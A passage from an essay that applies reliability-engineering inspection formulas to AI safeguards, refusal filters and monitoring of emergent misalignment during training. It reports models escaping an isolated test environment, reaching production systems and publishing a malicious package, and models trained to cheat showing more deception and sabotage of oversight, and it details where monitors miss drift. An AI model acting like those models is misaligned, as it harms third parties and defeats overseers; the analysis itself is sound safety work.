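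accident rate ≈ U × d

With two mains cuts a year (an assumed figure) and 1% unavailability, the hospital would lose all power once in 50 years. If it wants to get that down to a tolerable rate a, it can substitute a/d for U:

τ = 2 × M × a/d

If one blackout in 200 years is allowed, a is 0.005 per year, and the interval is 2 × 20 × 0.005/2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks. Maintenance software uses the same calculation. Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis*, a help page for one such program, lists the user's inputs as the mean time between failures of the protective device, the mean time between failures of whatever it protects, and the allowed mean time between multiple failures.

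The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, demands are rare and independent of the failure, the test finds every failure, and repair is quick. If repair is slow and takes an average time r, U becomes about λ(τ/2 + r).

Frequent demands change the result more. Lienhardt and colleagues model a system in which a failed demand exposes the fault and prompts a repair. In the notation used here, their result for constant rates is

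accident rate = (λd/(λ + d)) × [1 − (1 − e^(−(λ+d)τ))/((λ + d)τ)]

When demands are rare, this is U × d. When they are very frequent, it approaches λ, regardless of the test interval. If a car's brakes fail without warning, the driver finds out at the next junction, long before the next inspection. More frequent inspections would prevent almost nothing, and only more reliable brakes would help.

### Tests that do damage

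By the formulas so far, more testing is always better. In practice a test may put the protection out of action while it lasts. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds this lost time. If each test takes t hours, and a share f of tests lead to a repair of r hours, then approximately

U ≈ λτ/2 + (t + f × r)/τ

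The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the lowest unavailability:

τ* = √(2(t + f × r)/λ)

In Golay's example, the failure rate is 0.0001 per hour, a test takes 25 hours, and 1% of tests lead to a 60-hour repair. Unavailability is lowest, at 7.2%, with a test interval of about 716 hours, or roughly a month. Testing twice as often would raise unavailability to 8.9% and increase the cost of testing.

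A test can also introduce a fault. Among the harms of testing, Golay lists wear, used-up fuel, returning a unit to service incorrectly, and disconnecting the wrong component, and considers human error typically the most important factor. If each test has a chance p of leaving the device dead, the device stays dead until the next test, so U is about p + λτ/2. The failure-finding interval shrinks to 2 × M × (U − p). If p is greater than the tolerable unavailability, no interval is short enough, and the hospital needs a better test procedure.

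### Protections that fail together

A hospital that can't test often enough may buy a second generator. If the two fail independently and the mechanic tests both on the same day, the chance that both are dead at time t after the test is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. With λτ = 0.02, one generator is unavailable 1% of the time and the pair only 0.013%. Golay shows that alternating the tests, so that one generator is always halfway through its interval when the mechanic tests the other, lowers the average to 5(λτ)²/24. The average falls because the two generators are never both near the end of their intervals, when each is most likely to be dead.

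This arithmetic holds only if the two generators fail independently, but they share a fuel tank, and contaminated fuel would stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest correction assumes that a fraction β of each generator's failures also disables the other, which adds about βλτ/2 to the pair's unavailability. If β is 10% (an assumed figure), that term is 0.1%, several times larger than the 0.013% from independent failures. The second generator then reduces unavailability by a factor of about nine instead of 75, and a third on the same tank would hardly reduce it further.

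A mechanic who tests the generators in turn, one every τ/2, can also find bad fuel in half the time, provided that finding it in one leads to a check of the other.

### The same formula for an AI safeguard

The closest AI counterparts to the standby generator are safeguards against misuse. Trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. A misuse filter is a separate program, often another model, that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Either can stop working without affecting ordinary use. A model that has lost its refusals still answers cooking questions as well as before, and a person who gets weapon instructions from it has no reason to report the failure.

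An evident failure, by contrast, can be noticed within minutes. On 16 June 2026, requests to several Claude models began to return errors at 17:23 UTC. Anthropic had posted a notice by 17:29, even though the error rate reached only about 10%, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

Suppose a safeguard works for 100 days on average before failing silently, and the provider tolerates 1% unavailability (both figures assumed). The interval is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2 days. Longer intervals give these results:

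| Test interval | Unavailability, full formula | Short formula, λτ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 7 days | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 30 days | 14% | 15% |
| 90 days | 34% | 45% |
| 365 days | 73% | 183% |

The short formula is valid only when the interval is much shorter than the mean time to failure, so it doesn't apply to the last row. That row also shows the risk of yearly audits, since a safeguard with a mean time to failure of 100 days would be down most of the time if it were tested once a year.

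The mean of 100 days between failures is the least certain estimate in the calculation. By the rule of three, a provider would need 300 days without a failure to be 95% confident that the mean is at least 100 days, and few models go that long without an update. Failures may also not occur at a constant rate. If most occur at updates, testing right after each update will find them sooner than testing every second day.

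Testing an AI model mostly avoids the damage that testing does to machines, because prompts don't wear out the model's weights. A model that learns from its interactions may be an exception, since the auditor's prompts could end up in its training data. A provider can also test one copy of a model while the others keep serving users.

### Frequent requests from people who look for the gap

Harmful requests to a popular chatbot may not be as rare as mains cuts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from OpenAI, reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025. If we assume that one user in a million sends a request each week that a safeguard must stop, the safeguard faces 500 such requests a week. If it is unavailable 1% of the time, about five of them would get through each week. For a tolerable rate of one a year, with the same 100-day mean, the formula gives a test interval of 11 minutes.

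A failed demand on a chatbot gives the user what they wanted, so it doesn't expose the fault. With tests every two days, the fault stays open for one day on average and lets through about 71 requests in that time. The yearly total is around 260, in bursts separated by months with none. If each failed demand exposed the fault, as Lienhardt and colleagues assume, the same test interval would lead to about one accident per fault, or between three and four a year. A provider would therefore gain a lot by making failed demands visible, for instance by having people or another model check a sample of the answers.

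The assumption that demands occur independently of failures is even more doubtful. A dead generator doesn't make mains cuts more frequent, but people who want a harmful answer can keep probing a safeguard, and once one of them finds a gap they can tell others. The relevant figure is therefore the rate of demands while the safeguard is down, which may be far higher than usual.

To extend the formula to attackers, suppose that after a failure the number of harmful requests per day starts at zero and grows by g every day as word spreads. A gap that stays open for s days then lets through gs²/2 requests. The average over all possible failure times in the test interval τ is gτ²/6 requests per failure, so the accident rate is λgτ²/6. Halving the test interval would cut accidents to a quarter, whereas for the generator it would only halve them. More frequent testing therefore reduces accidents more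 when attackers cause them than when chance does, as long as the provider closes the gap as soon as it finds it.

Sometimes the demand itself causes the failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. The models had then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An isolation barrier is a protective function too, but the models inside were looking for a way through it. The mean time to failure of such a barrier depends on how capable those models are, so an estimate based on last year's models is probably too long for this year's.

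### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Providers can put several safeguards in a row, such as trained refusal, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, all three are down together about one millionth of the time. If one failure in ten disables all three, they are down together about one thousandth of the time.

There are good reasons to expect layers of safeguards to share some failures. A filter made by fine-tuning the model it guards may misread the same odd phrasing as the model, and a fault in the serving software may affect everything that runs on it. β is hard to estimate for real safeguards because it requires a record of failures in which somebody also checked the other layers.

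Software checks have the same layered structure. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic describes a bug that made its coding tool, Claude Code, discard the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic says the faulty change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and the other repositories needed to understand it, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Counting those checks as independent layers would be a mistake.

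Using different components reduces shared failures but can make faults harder to diagnose. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, and when three bugs appeared in its serving systems in August 2025, they affected different platforms and models at different rates, and no single bug degraded everything. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that the mixed symptoms produced confusing user reports that pointed to no one cause.

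### How long real degradations lasted

The cases with the best-documented dates concern the quality of answers and hardly involve misuse safeguards. They still show how long a change in behaviour can last before a provider finds and reverses it.

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

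Before release, OpenAI's evaluations had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Repeating the same tests every two days would have found nothing, so the formula's assumption of a perfect test was completely wrong here. Early use and user feedback revealed the fault within three days.

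Anthropic's three serving bugs lasted longer. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It lasted from 5 August to 4 September and had a greater effect from 29 August, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page. InfoQ reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug corrupted the output of Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison (2025) writes that an Opus bug Anthropic had reported earlier lasted 56.5 hours, which fits the Opus dates.

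The third was a compiler fault that affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The status page lists what appears to be the same fault as lasting from 26 August to 5 September, and a later update says it also affected Opus 3. Anthropic opened its investigation in the first week of September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic also said detailed user reports had helped isolate the bugs.

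It happened again in spring 2026, through three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It announced the change in the product and reversed it on 7 April after users objected. A second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing reasoning at every turn. Two unrelated internal changes made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

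The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. Nolan (2026) had already covered the complaints on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

With a test every two days, a fault would have gone undetected for one day on average and two at most. One can also calculate, without assuming a mean time to failure, how rare each kind of episode would have to be to take up at most 1% of the time.

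| Change | Began | Provider noticed | Ended | Duration | Within 1% if it happens once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | 5 days | 16 months |
| Claude routing bug | 5 August 2025 | First week of September | 4 September | 30 days | 8 years |
| Claude compiler bug | 26 August 2025 | First week of September | 5 September | 10 days | 2.7 years |
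| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Soon after, from complaints | 7 April | 34 days | 9 years |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By early April | 10 April | 15 days | 4 years |
| Claude Code, short answers | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days | 13 months |

The five Claude episodes all began within nine months of each other, so Anthropic was well outside a 1% limit if every affected day counts as a full day of failure. That count is too harsh for quality, because the routing bug affected only a small percentage of requests for most of its 30 days. If the average share was 2% (an assumed figure), the bug amounted to 0.6 days of complete failure.

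The discount would be misleading for a safeguard, because an attacker can try again. If a filter misses 2% of harmful requests at random, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The onsets also fall into two clusters, one in August and one in March and April, which doesn't look much like a constant failure rate.

In most of these cases, users reported the problem because their own answers got worse. A failed safeguard harms other people, so a provider can't count on users to report it. The failure that took longest to find was a failed safeguard. Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which its models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. One model accessed a real company's production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000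 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*).

Anthropic found these incidents because it began to review its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that should have been included. In August, staff found that set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for roughly seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious.

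Both of the engineers' corrections apply here. All four incidents happened in environments built by the same outside partner, so they look like a common-cause failure. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so the test removed one protection while the barrier meant to replace it was already down.

The people who run these evaluations hardly need a failure-finding interval for a barrier like this, because they schedule every demand on it. Before each run, a program inside the test environment can try to reach an outside address. This check takes seconds and would probably have exposed the misconfiguration. The hospital can't test its generator just before each mains cut, because it doesn't know when the next one will come.

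## Failures that give warning, and how fast they develop

Finding a fault while it is still developing is better than finding it after the item has failed. For example, a voltage reading can reveal a weak generator battery before it fails. The warning window runs from when an inspection could first detect the developing fault to when the item fails.

Maintenance engineers call the time between a potential failure, when a fault can be detected, and a functional failure the P-F interval. Reliabilityweb's *SDIPF Asset Lifecycle Value Chain* traces the idea to Nowlan and Heap, who explained it with metal fatigue. An engineer works out how fast a part loses its resistance to failure, then chooses an inspection interval that leaves ample opportunity to find the fault before the part fails.

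### How a crack grows

After thousands of flights, the repeated strain of pressurising the cabin may start a crack at a rivet hole. At first the crack is too small for any inspection to find. It grows to a detectable length, a_d, which depends on the inspection method, and then to a critical length, a_c, at which the remaining metal can't carry the load and the part breaks.

A crack grows faster as it gets longer, because a longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip. Engineers often describe this with the Paris law:

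da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants for the material. ΔK measures how much the stress around the tip varies during a cycle. Under a steady pattern of loading, it rises with the square root of a. If m is 2, the crack grows by a constant fraction g per cycle, and the warning window in cycles is

W = ln(a_c/a_d)/g

With a detectable length of 2 mm, a critical length of 40 mm and g = 0.0003 (all assumed), W is about 10,000 cycles. Halfway through the window the crack is 9 mm long, and it grows the remaining 31 mm in the second half. An instrument that could find 1 mm cracks would add about 2,300 cycles to W.

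Aircraft designers assume that cracks will occur. Under a design rule called damage tolerance, a cracked structure must stay strong enough until an inspection finds the crack, which must happen before the crack reaches its critical length. Engineers schedule inspections based on how fast cracks grow and how much load the cracked structure can still carry. New types of aeroplane have had to meet this requirement since 1978, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, a rule on repairs and alterations.

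Designers can also lengthen the window. The FAA advisory circular *AC 25.571-1* (1978) lists features such as crack stoppers, which slow a crack's growth, and multiple load paths, which let neighbouring parts carry a broken part's load. It also lists materials and stress levels that make cracks grow slowly.

### How many inspections fit in the window

An inspection is useful only if it leaves time to act. Let r be the response time, from the inspection until somebody has repaired the part or taken it out of service. The usable window is then W − r. Nobody knows in advance when a crack will become detectable, and in the worst case it does so just after an inspection. The number of inspections certain to fall inside the usable window is therefore

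n = ⌊(W − r)/τ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

Suppose W is 10,000 cycles, τ is 4,000 and r is 0. The schedule then guarantees two inspections, because 10,000/4,000 = 2.5. If the crack becomes detectable just after an inspection, mechanics inspect the part 4,000 and 8,000 cycles later, and it breaks before the third inspection at 12,000. If the crack becomes detectable shortly before an inspection, they get three. But if the airline keeps flying for 3,000 cycles while it waits for a replacement part, the usable window is 7,000 cycles and the schedule guarantees only one inspection.

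The custom is to inspect at intervals of half the window. ReliaSoft's *On-Condition Maintenance Using P-F Interval or Failure Detection Threshold (FDT)* describes this as adequate in practice, citing a textbook by the maintenance engineer John Moubray. The first inspection then comes no later than halfway through the window, which leaves at least half the window for the response. This interval guarantees only one useful inspection, because in the worst case the second comes at the end of the window, too late to act.

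Military aircraft engineers leave a similar margin. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of a design handbook, requires a structure to survive longer than the planned inspection interval, in case cracks grow faster in service than in calculations and laboratory tests. For certain structures that mechanics can inspect only at a depot, AFGROW gives a repeat interval of half the adjacent structure's remaining time to failure. If the damage would be visible in a walk around the aircraft, the interval is ten flights.

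An inspection interval of half the warning window can be too long if the failure could kill someone or if a single inspection may miss the fault. Writing for Reliabilityweb, Gary West gives the example of a structure held together by 12 bolts, which might collapse if any four came loose. The warning window is two years, and a US Navy formula that allows for missed faults gives an interval of 0.4 years, a fifth of the window.

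### Why average life is the wrong input

When a fault gives warning, the inspection interval depends on how long the warning lasts. This may have little to do with the item's average life, which the formula for hidden failures uses to set the interval.

ReliaSoft gives data on five pipes at an oil refinery that became clogged with deposits. A pipe counted as failed when its deposit exceeded 5 inches, and engineers treated 3.5 inches as an obvious warning. The pipes lasted 15.2 months on average, but the warning came only two to three months before failure.

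Inspecting at intervals of half the average life, at about 7.6 and 15.2 months, would have caught one pipe two weeks before it failed and missed the other four. By 15.2 months, three of those had already failed and the fourth had not yet reached the warning thickness. Inspecting at intervals of half the average window, or about every 1.2 months, would have caught all five.

A part that lasts 50 years on average but breaks one month after a crack becomes detectable (assumed figures) still needs an inspection every two weeks once cracks are possible. The operator can at most use good data on age to decide when to begin inspecting.

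### When no interval works

Some windows are too short to use. West lists four conditions for this type of inspection. There must be a clear sign of developing failure, the window must be reasonably consistent, mechanics must be able to inspect more often than once per window, and enough time must remain after detection to be useful.

Suppose a model's behaviour goes from the first detectable change to unacceptable in two days, and an audit takes five. The audit is part of the response time, so the usable window is 2 − 5 = −3 days, and no audit interval τ is short enough to prevent the failure. Even if auditors started a new audit every hour, each result would describe the model as it was five days earlier, and the first report of the fault would arrive at least three days after the failure. The audits could still limit how long the failure lasted, as tests for hidden failures do.

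Adding more overlapping audits would cost more without solving the problem. Each audit would have to be faster, or the window longer.

### How quickly narrow training can change a model

The closest AI counterpart to a crack-growth curve comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on code with deliberate security flaws. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, which suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

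The effect can appear after little training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in 43 steps that each used a batch of 128 examples. They saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, about every five steps and compared it with a copy trained on secure code, using 720 completions of neutral sentence openings. In seven runs, across five of the models, the model became significantly more misaligned than its control. For each of these runs, the table gives the last checkpoint before the difference became significant.

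| Model and run | Parameters | Last safe step | Examples seen | Share of coding task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 671 billion | 8 | 1,024 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 671 billion | 8 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 235 billion | 24 | 3,072 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 235 billion | 12 | 1,536 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 28 | 3,584 | 87% |
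| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 36 | 4,608 | 99% |

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap from the control stayed near zero until step 8, then widened sharply. Copies were saved about five steps apart, so the change may have taken one step or several, but even five steps is only 640 examples. The two Qwen3-235B runs became misaligned at quite different points, so the window doesn't look "reasonably consistent" either. The label "safe" is also too strong, because 720 answers can miss a small difference.

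The subject of the training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 38.6% of the task.

Other results look more gradual. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. In most cases, misalignment rose smoothly as the training loss fell (the loss measures how badly a model predicts its training examples). Misalignment could still rise abruptly over time, because the loss itself can fall steeply within a few training steps.

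Some of the abruptness may also come from how researchers measure it. In the usual test, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and only answers below 30 count as misaligned. If a model's typical score fell from 90 to 40, the number of misaligned answers would hardly change, but it would jump once scores fell below 30. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raises this general problem, citing earlier work in which new abilities that seemed sudden turned out to be gradual under a smoother measure. An auditor who records the scores themselves can probably detect a change earlier, with almost no extra work.

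Changes in style might also give warning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an August 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, in which alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. But harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's style, so an alarm based on style would probably give many false alarms.

Reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses on its live product, can produce the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers, and it became more misaligned as training went on. They found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but those models did show more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The broken tool calls that Composer learned to make were a mild case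 of such cheating.

The time a training step takes depends on the hardware and the batch size, so these step counts don't convert directly into hours. As a rough comparison, Cursor's loop uses billions of tokens per five-hour cycle, while DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after about one million tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per example. Cursor's model is unlikely to change as fast, because its data is not deliberately harmful and a reward carries less information than a written answer. Still, the whole warning window could fit inside a single update, in which case an auditor who saw only the released versions would see no warning before the model failed.

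Retraining may correct a misaligned model more slowly than it first appears. OpenAI brought its misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misalignment with 30 steps of training on 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly fast recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, after training it on 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. A provider that needs to respond quickly should probably restore an older version of the model rather than rely on retraining.

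### Whether a model's internals give earlier warning

A more sensitive instrument lengthens the warning window by finding cracks while they are smaller. OpenAI hopes that examining a model's internal activity could lead to an "early warning system" during training, because that activity might change before the model's answers do.

The best evidence for this from a large model comes from Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, to look for features that became more active after harmful training. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better, so it seems to be part of the cause of the misalignment.

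In some cases the feature predicted misalignment before the model's sampled answers showed any. But Wang and colleagues' test of those answers used 44 prompts, which could easily miss behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers. A larger test might have detected the change just as early.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested the timing on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first found directions in each model's internal activity that correspond to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The harmlessness direction, for example, was the difference between the original model's average activity when it was told to be safe and when it was told to ignore safety. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its activity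 had moved along each of the seven directions. A statistical model fitted to other training runs then predicted the share of misaligned answers from these measurements, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

The monitor was very accurate on runs with new training data, missing 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagging 5 of 251 safe ones. It also distinguished harmful training from harmless training fairly well. In one comparison, models trained on the same prompts about extreme sports, with either reckless or safety-conscious answers. The safety-conscious answers also shifted the models' internal activity, in one model 72% as far as the reckless answers did, but the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints.

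The alarm gave little advance warning, though. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it came before the behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Measurements were ten steps apart, so they could have missed a lead of a few steps. All five safe checkpoints that the alarm flagged also came from runs that later became dangerous. But the four late alarms are hard to reconcile with a signal that reliably comes before the behaviour.

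Other evidence on timing is mixed. In June 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp internal transition at about the point where misalignment began. They had trained only a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Rao and colleagues repeated the setup and found an internal jump near step 200, but the rise in misaligned answers had come earlier, as soon as the harmful training started. The jump did not recur in later rounds of training.

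The internal change can happen too fast to give warning. When Nghiem and colleagues trained adapters, the change built up over about 60 steps, but when they trained all the weights, it reached its full size by step 10, the first checkpoint they measured.

An internal monitor also needs calibrating to the model and the kind of training. Without recalibration, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when they trained all the weights. A version fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen 14B, but refitting it on that model's data cut the misses to 16%. If the starting model was already misaligned, the alarm never went off, and recalibration didn't produce a reliable monitor. This is a serious problem for a model that keeps learning in use, because the provider may have to recalibrate on a version that has already drifted.

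Most of the evidence on timing comes from small models. The largest model Nghiem and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, and the only model Rao and colleagues tested was the same size. Schreiber and Goldstein mention another promising method, which compares changes in the weights with a known direction of misalignment, but it has been shown only on models of 7 billion parameters. They also cite Arturi and colleagues (2025), who found that different kinds of harmful training changed a shared part of the weights in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. If that holds for large models, one monitor might cover several kinds of harm. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code produced consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, the sizes at which these monitors have been tested least. Nghiem and colleagues also leave out deliberately hidden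 backdoors and models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

Another kind of early warning comes within a single answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) used a simple classifier on the internal activity of open reasoning models. The classifier could predict a misaligned answer before the model had finished reasoning, and was more accurate than human readers or monitors that read only the text. This could help a provider block a harmful answer, but it doesn't show whether the model will be worse next week.

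The strongest case for internal monitoring may be that it takes little compute. Nghiem and colleagues' method doesn't require the model to write any answers or a second model to grade them. It may therefore shorten the response time even if it doesn't lengthen the window. With the same two-day window, if an internal check takes one hour and restoring the old version takes 24 hours, about as long as it took OpenAI in April 2025, the usable window is 48 − 25 = 23 hours. Monitoring every 12 hours then guarantees at least one check in that time.

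The provider would have to act on the alarm without waiting for the five-day audit. If 0.9% of checks on a safe model raised an alarm, as in the extreme-sports comparison, two checks a day would cause a needless rollback about every eight weeks.

### When inspection cannot work, redesign

Reliability-centred maintenance requires the manufacturer to redesign an item if its failure could kill someone and no scheduled task can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the failure would only cost money, redesign is optional, and the operator may let the item fail.

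Aviation has a similar rule for widespread fatigue damage. In an old airframe, small cracks can form at many neighbouring rivet holes. Each is hard to find and does little harm alone, but they can suddenly join up, which leaves much less time to find them. The FAA (1998) treated the onset of widespread cracking as the point at which the original inspection programme can no longer keep an aircraft safe. Under the FAA's *AC 25.571-1D*, for structure susceptible to such damage, manufacturers may use inspections only to supplement the replacement or modification of parts.

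The same circular mentions landing gear as a structure that may not suit damage-tolerant design. Manufacturers can give it a safe life instead, meaning airlines retire it before a dangerous crack is likely to form.

For an AI model, the most drastic redesign is to freeze the weights between audited releases. Training then can't cause emergent misalignment while the model is in use, but the model also stops learning from its users. Stored memory, new instructions or a change in users could still cause drift.

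A provider could instead limit how much each update changes the model, much as an aircraft designer chooses a material in which cracks grow slowly. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The alignment gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. Stopping early also helped. In five of the seven runs in the table, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. Training an adapter instead of all the weights might also slow the change, which took 60 steps rather than ten in Nghiem and colleagues' experiments.

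These limits don't work for every kind of training. With the medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein never found a checkpoint that had learned 90% of the task and was still aligned. A hundred small updates in the same direction may also change a model as much as one large update. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full audit, rather than with the version just before it. It could also cap the number of updates between full audits.

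Testing before release also solves the timing problem, because a model can't harm users while it waits for release, just as cabin pressure can't grow a crack while the aircraft is parked. A five-day audit then delays the release by five days instead of leaving users exposed for five days, however quickly the model changed during training. The tests still have to check for the right fault, which OpenAI's tests of the flattering version of GPT-4o did not.

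The delay is a serious problem for a product like Cursor's, whose training loop could produce 24 versions during one five-day audit. The provider would have to release far fewer versions or use a much shorter test.

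## The inspection schedule that costs least

The intervals so far were all chosen to meet a target, such as 1% unavailability or at least one useful inspection per warning window. Without a target, an operator can choose the schedule that minimises the combined cost of checking and undetected failure. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan solved this problem in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963), and most later work on inspection costs starts from their solution.

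They considered a unit that starts work at time 0 and fails, without any sign, at a random time with distribution F and density f. The operator checks it at times T(1), T(2) and so on. Each check costs c1, takes no time, finds any failure and does the unit no harm. Each unit of time between a failure and the check that finds it costs c2. If the unit fails at time t, between the kth check and the next, the operator pays for k + 1 checks and for T(k+1) − t of undetected failure. The expected cost is therefore

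C = Σ ∫ [c1(k + 1) + c2(T(k+1) − t)] f(t) dt

where each integral runs from T(k) to T(k+1), the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, …, and T(0) = 0. Nakagawa's *Inspection Policies* (2005), a textbook chapter, adds the price of replacing the failed unit. That price is the same under every schedule, so it doesn't change the best times to check.

### When to make the next check

The cheapest schedule satisfies

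T(k+1) − T(k) = [F(T(k)) − F(T(k−1))] / f(T(k)) − c1/c2

To see why, suppose the operator delays the kth check by a minute. If the unit has failed since the previous check, the failure lasts a minute longer, which adds an expected cost of c2 × [F(T(k)) − F(T(k−1))]. But the unit may also fail during the extra minute, with probability f(T(k)). The delayed check then catches a failure that would otherwise have lasted until the next check, which saves the operator c2 × (T(k+1) − T(k)) plus the cost of that next check, c1. On the best schedule, the expected saving equals the expected added cost, which gives the condition above.

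Each check time follows from the two before it, so the operator only has to find the first, by trial and error. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan start with the T(1) at which the expected cost of undetected failure equals the cost of one check, and calculate the rest from there. The first check was too late if any interval comes out longer than the one before it, and too early if any interval comes out negative.

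This procedure assumes that the ratio f(t + Δ)/f(t) falls as t increases, which implies that the failure rate rises with age. Checks should then become more frequent over time, since a new unit rarely fails and early checks would mostly be wasted. If we take the time unit in one of Nakagawa's examples to be an hour, the lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and a scale of 500 hours, and a check costs as much as 10 hours of undetected failure. The first check comes after 206 hours and the second 102 hours later, while the ninth and tenth are 53 hours apart.

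When the failure rate falls with age, the intervals lengthen instead. In *Sequential Determination of Inspection Epochs for Reliability Systems with General Life Time*, Zacks and Fenske (1972) studied such a case for a system of many components and found that the best interval grew from 148 hours to 169 by the seventh inspection. A schedule like this would suit an AI provider if serious faults mostly showed up soon after an update. There is little evidence yet, though, that a model's true failure rate falls in the weeks after an update.

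### A constant failure rate

If the failure rate is a constant λ, a unit that has just passed a check is as good as new, so all the intervals are equal. Putting F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) and T(k) = kT into the condition gives

T = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ − c1/c2

or, rearranged,

e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc1/c2

When λT is small, the left side is close to (λT)²/2, so

T ≈ √(2c1/(λc2))

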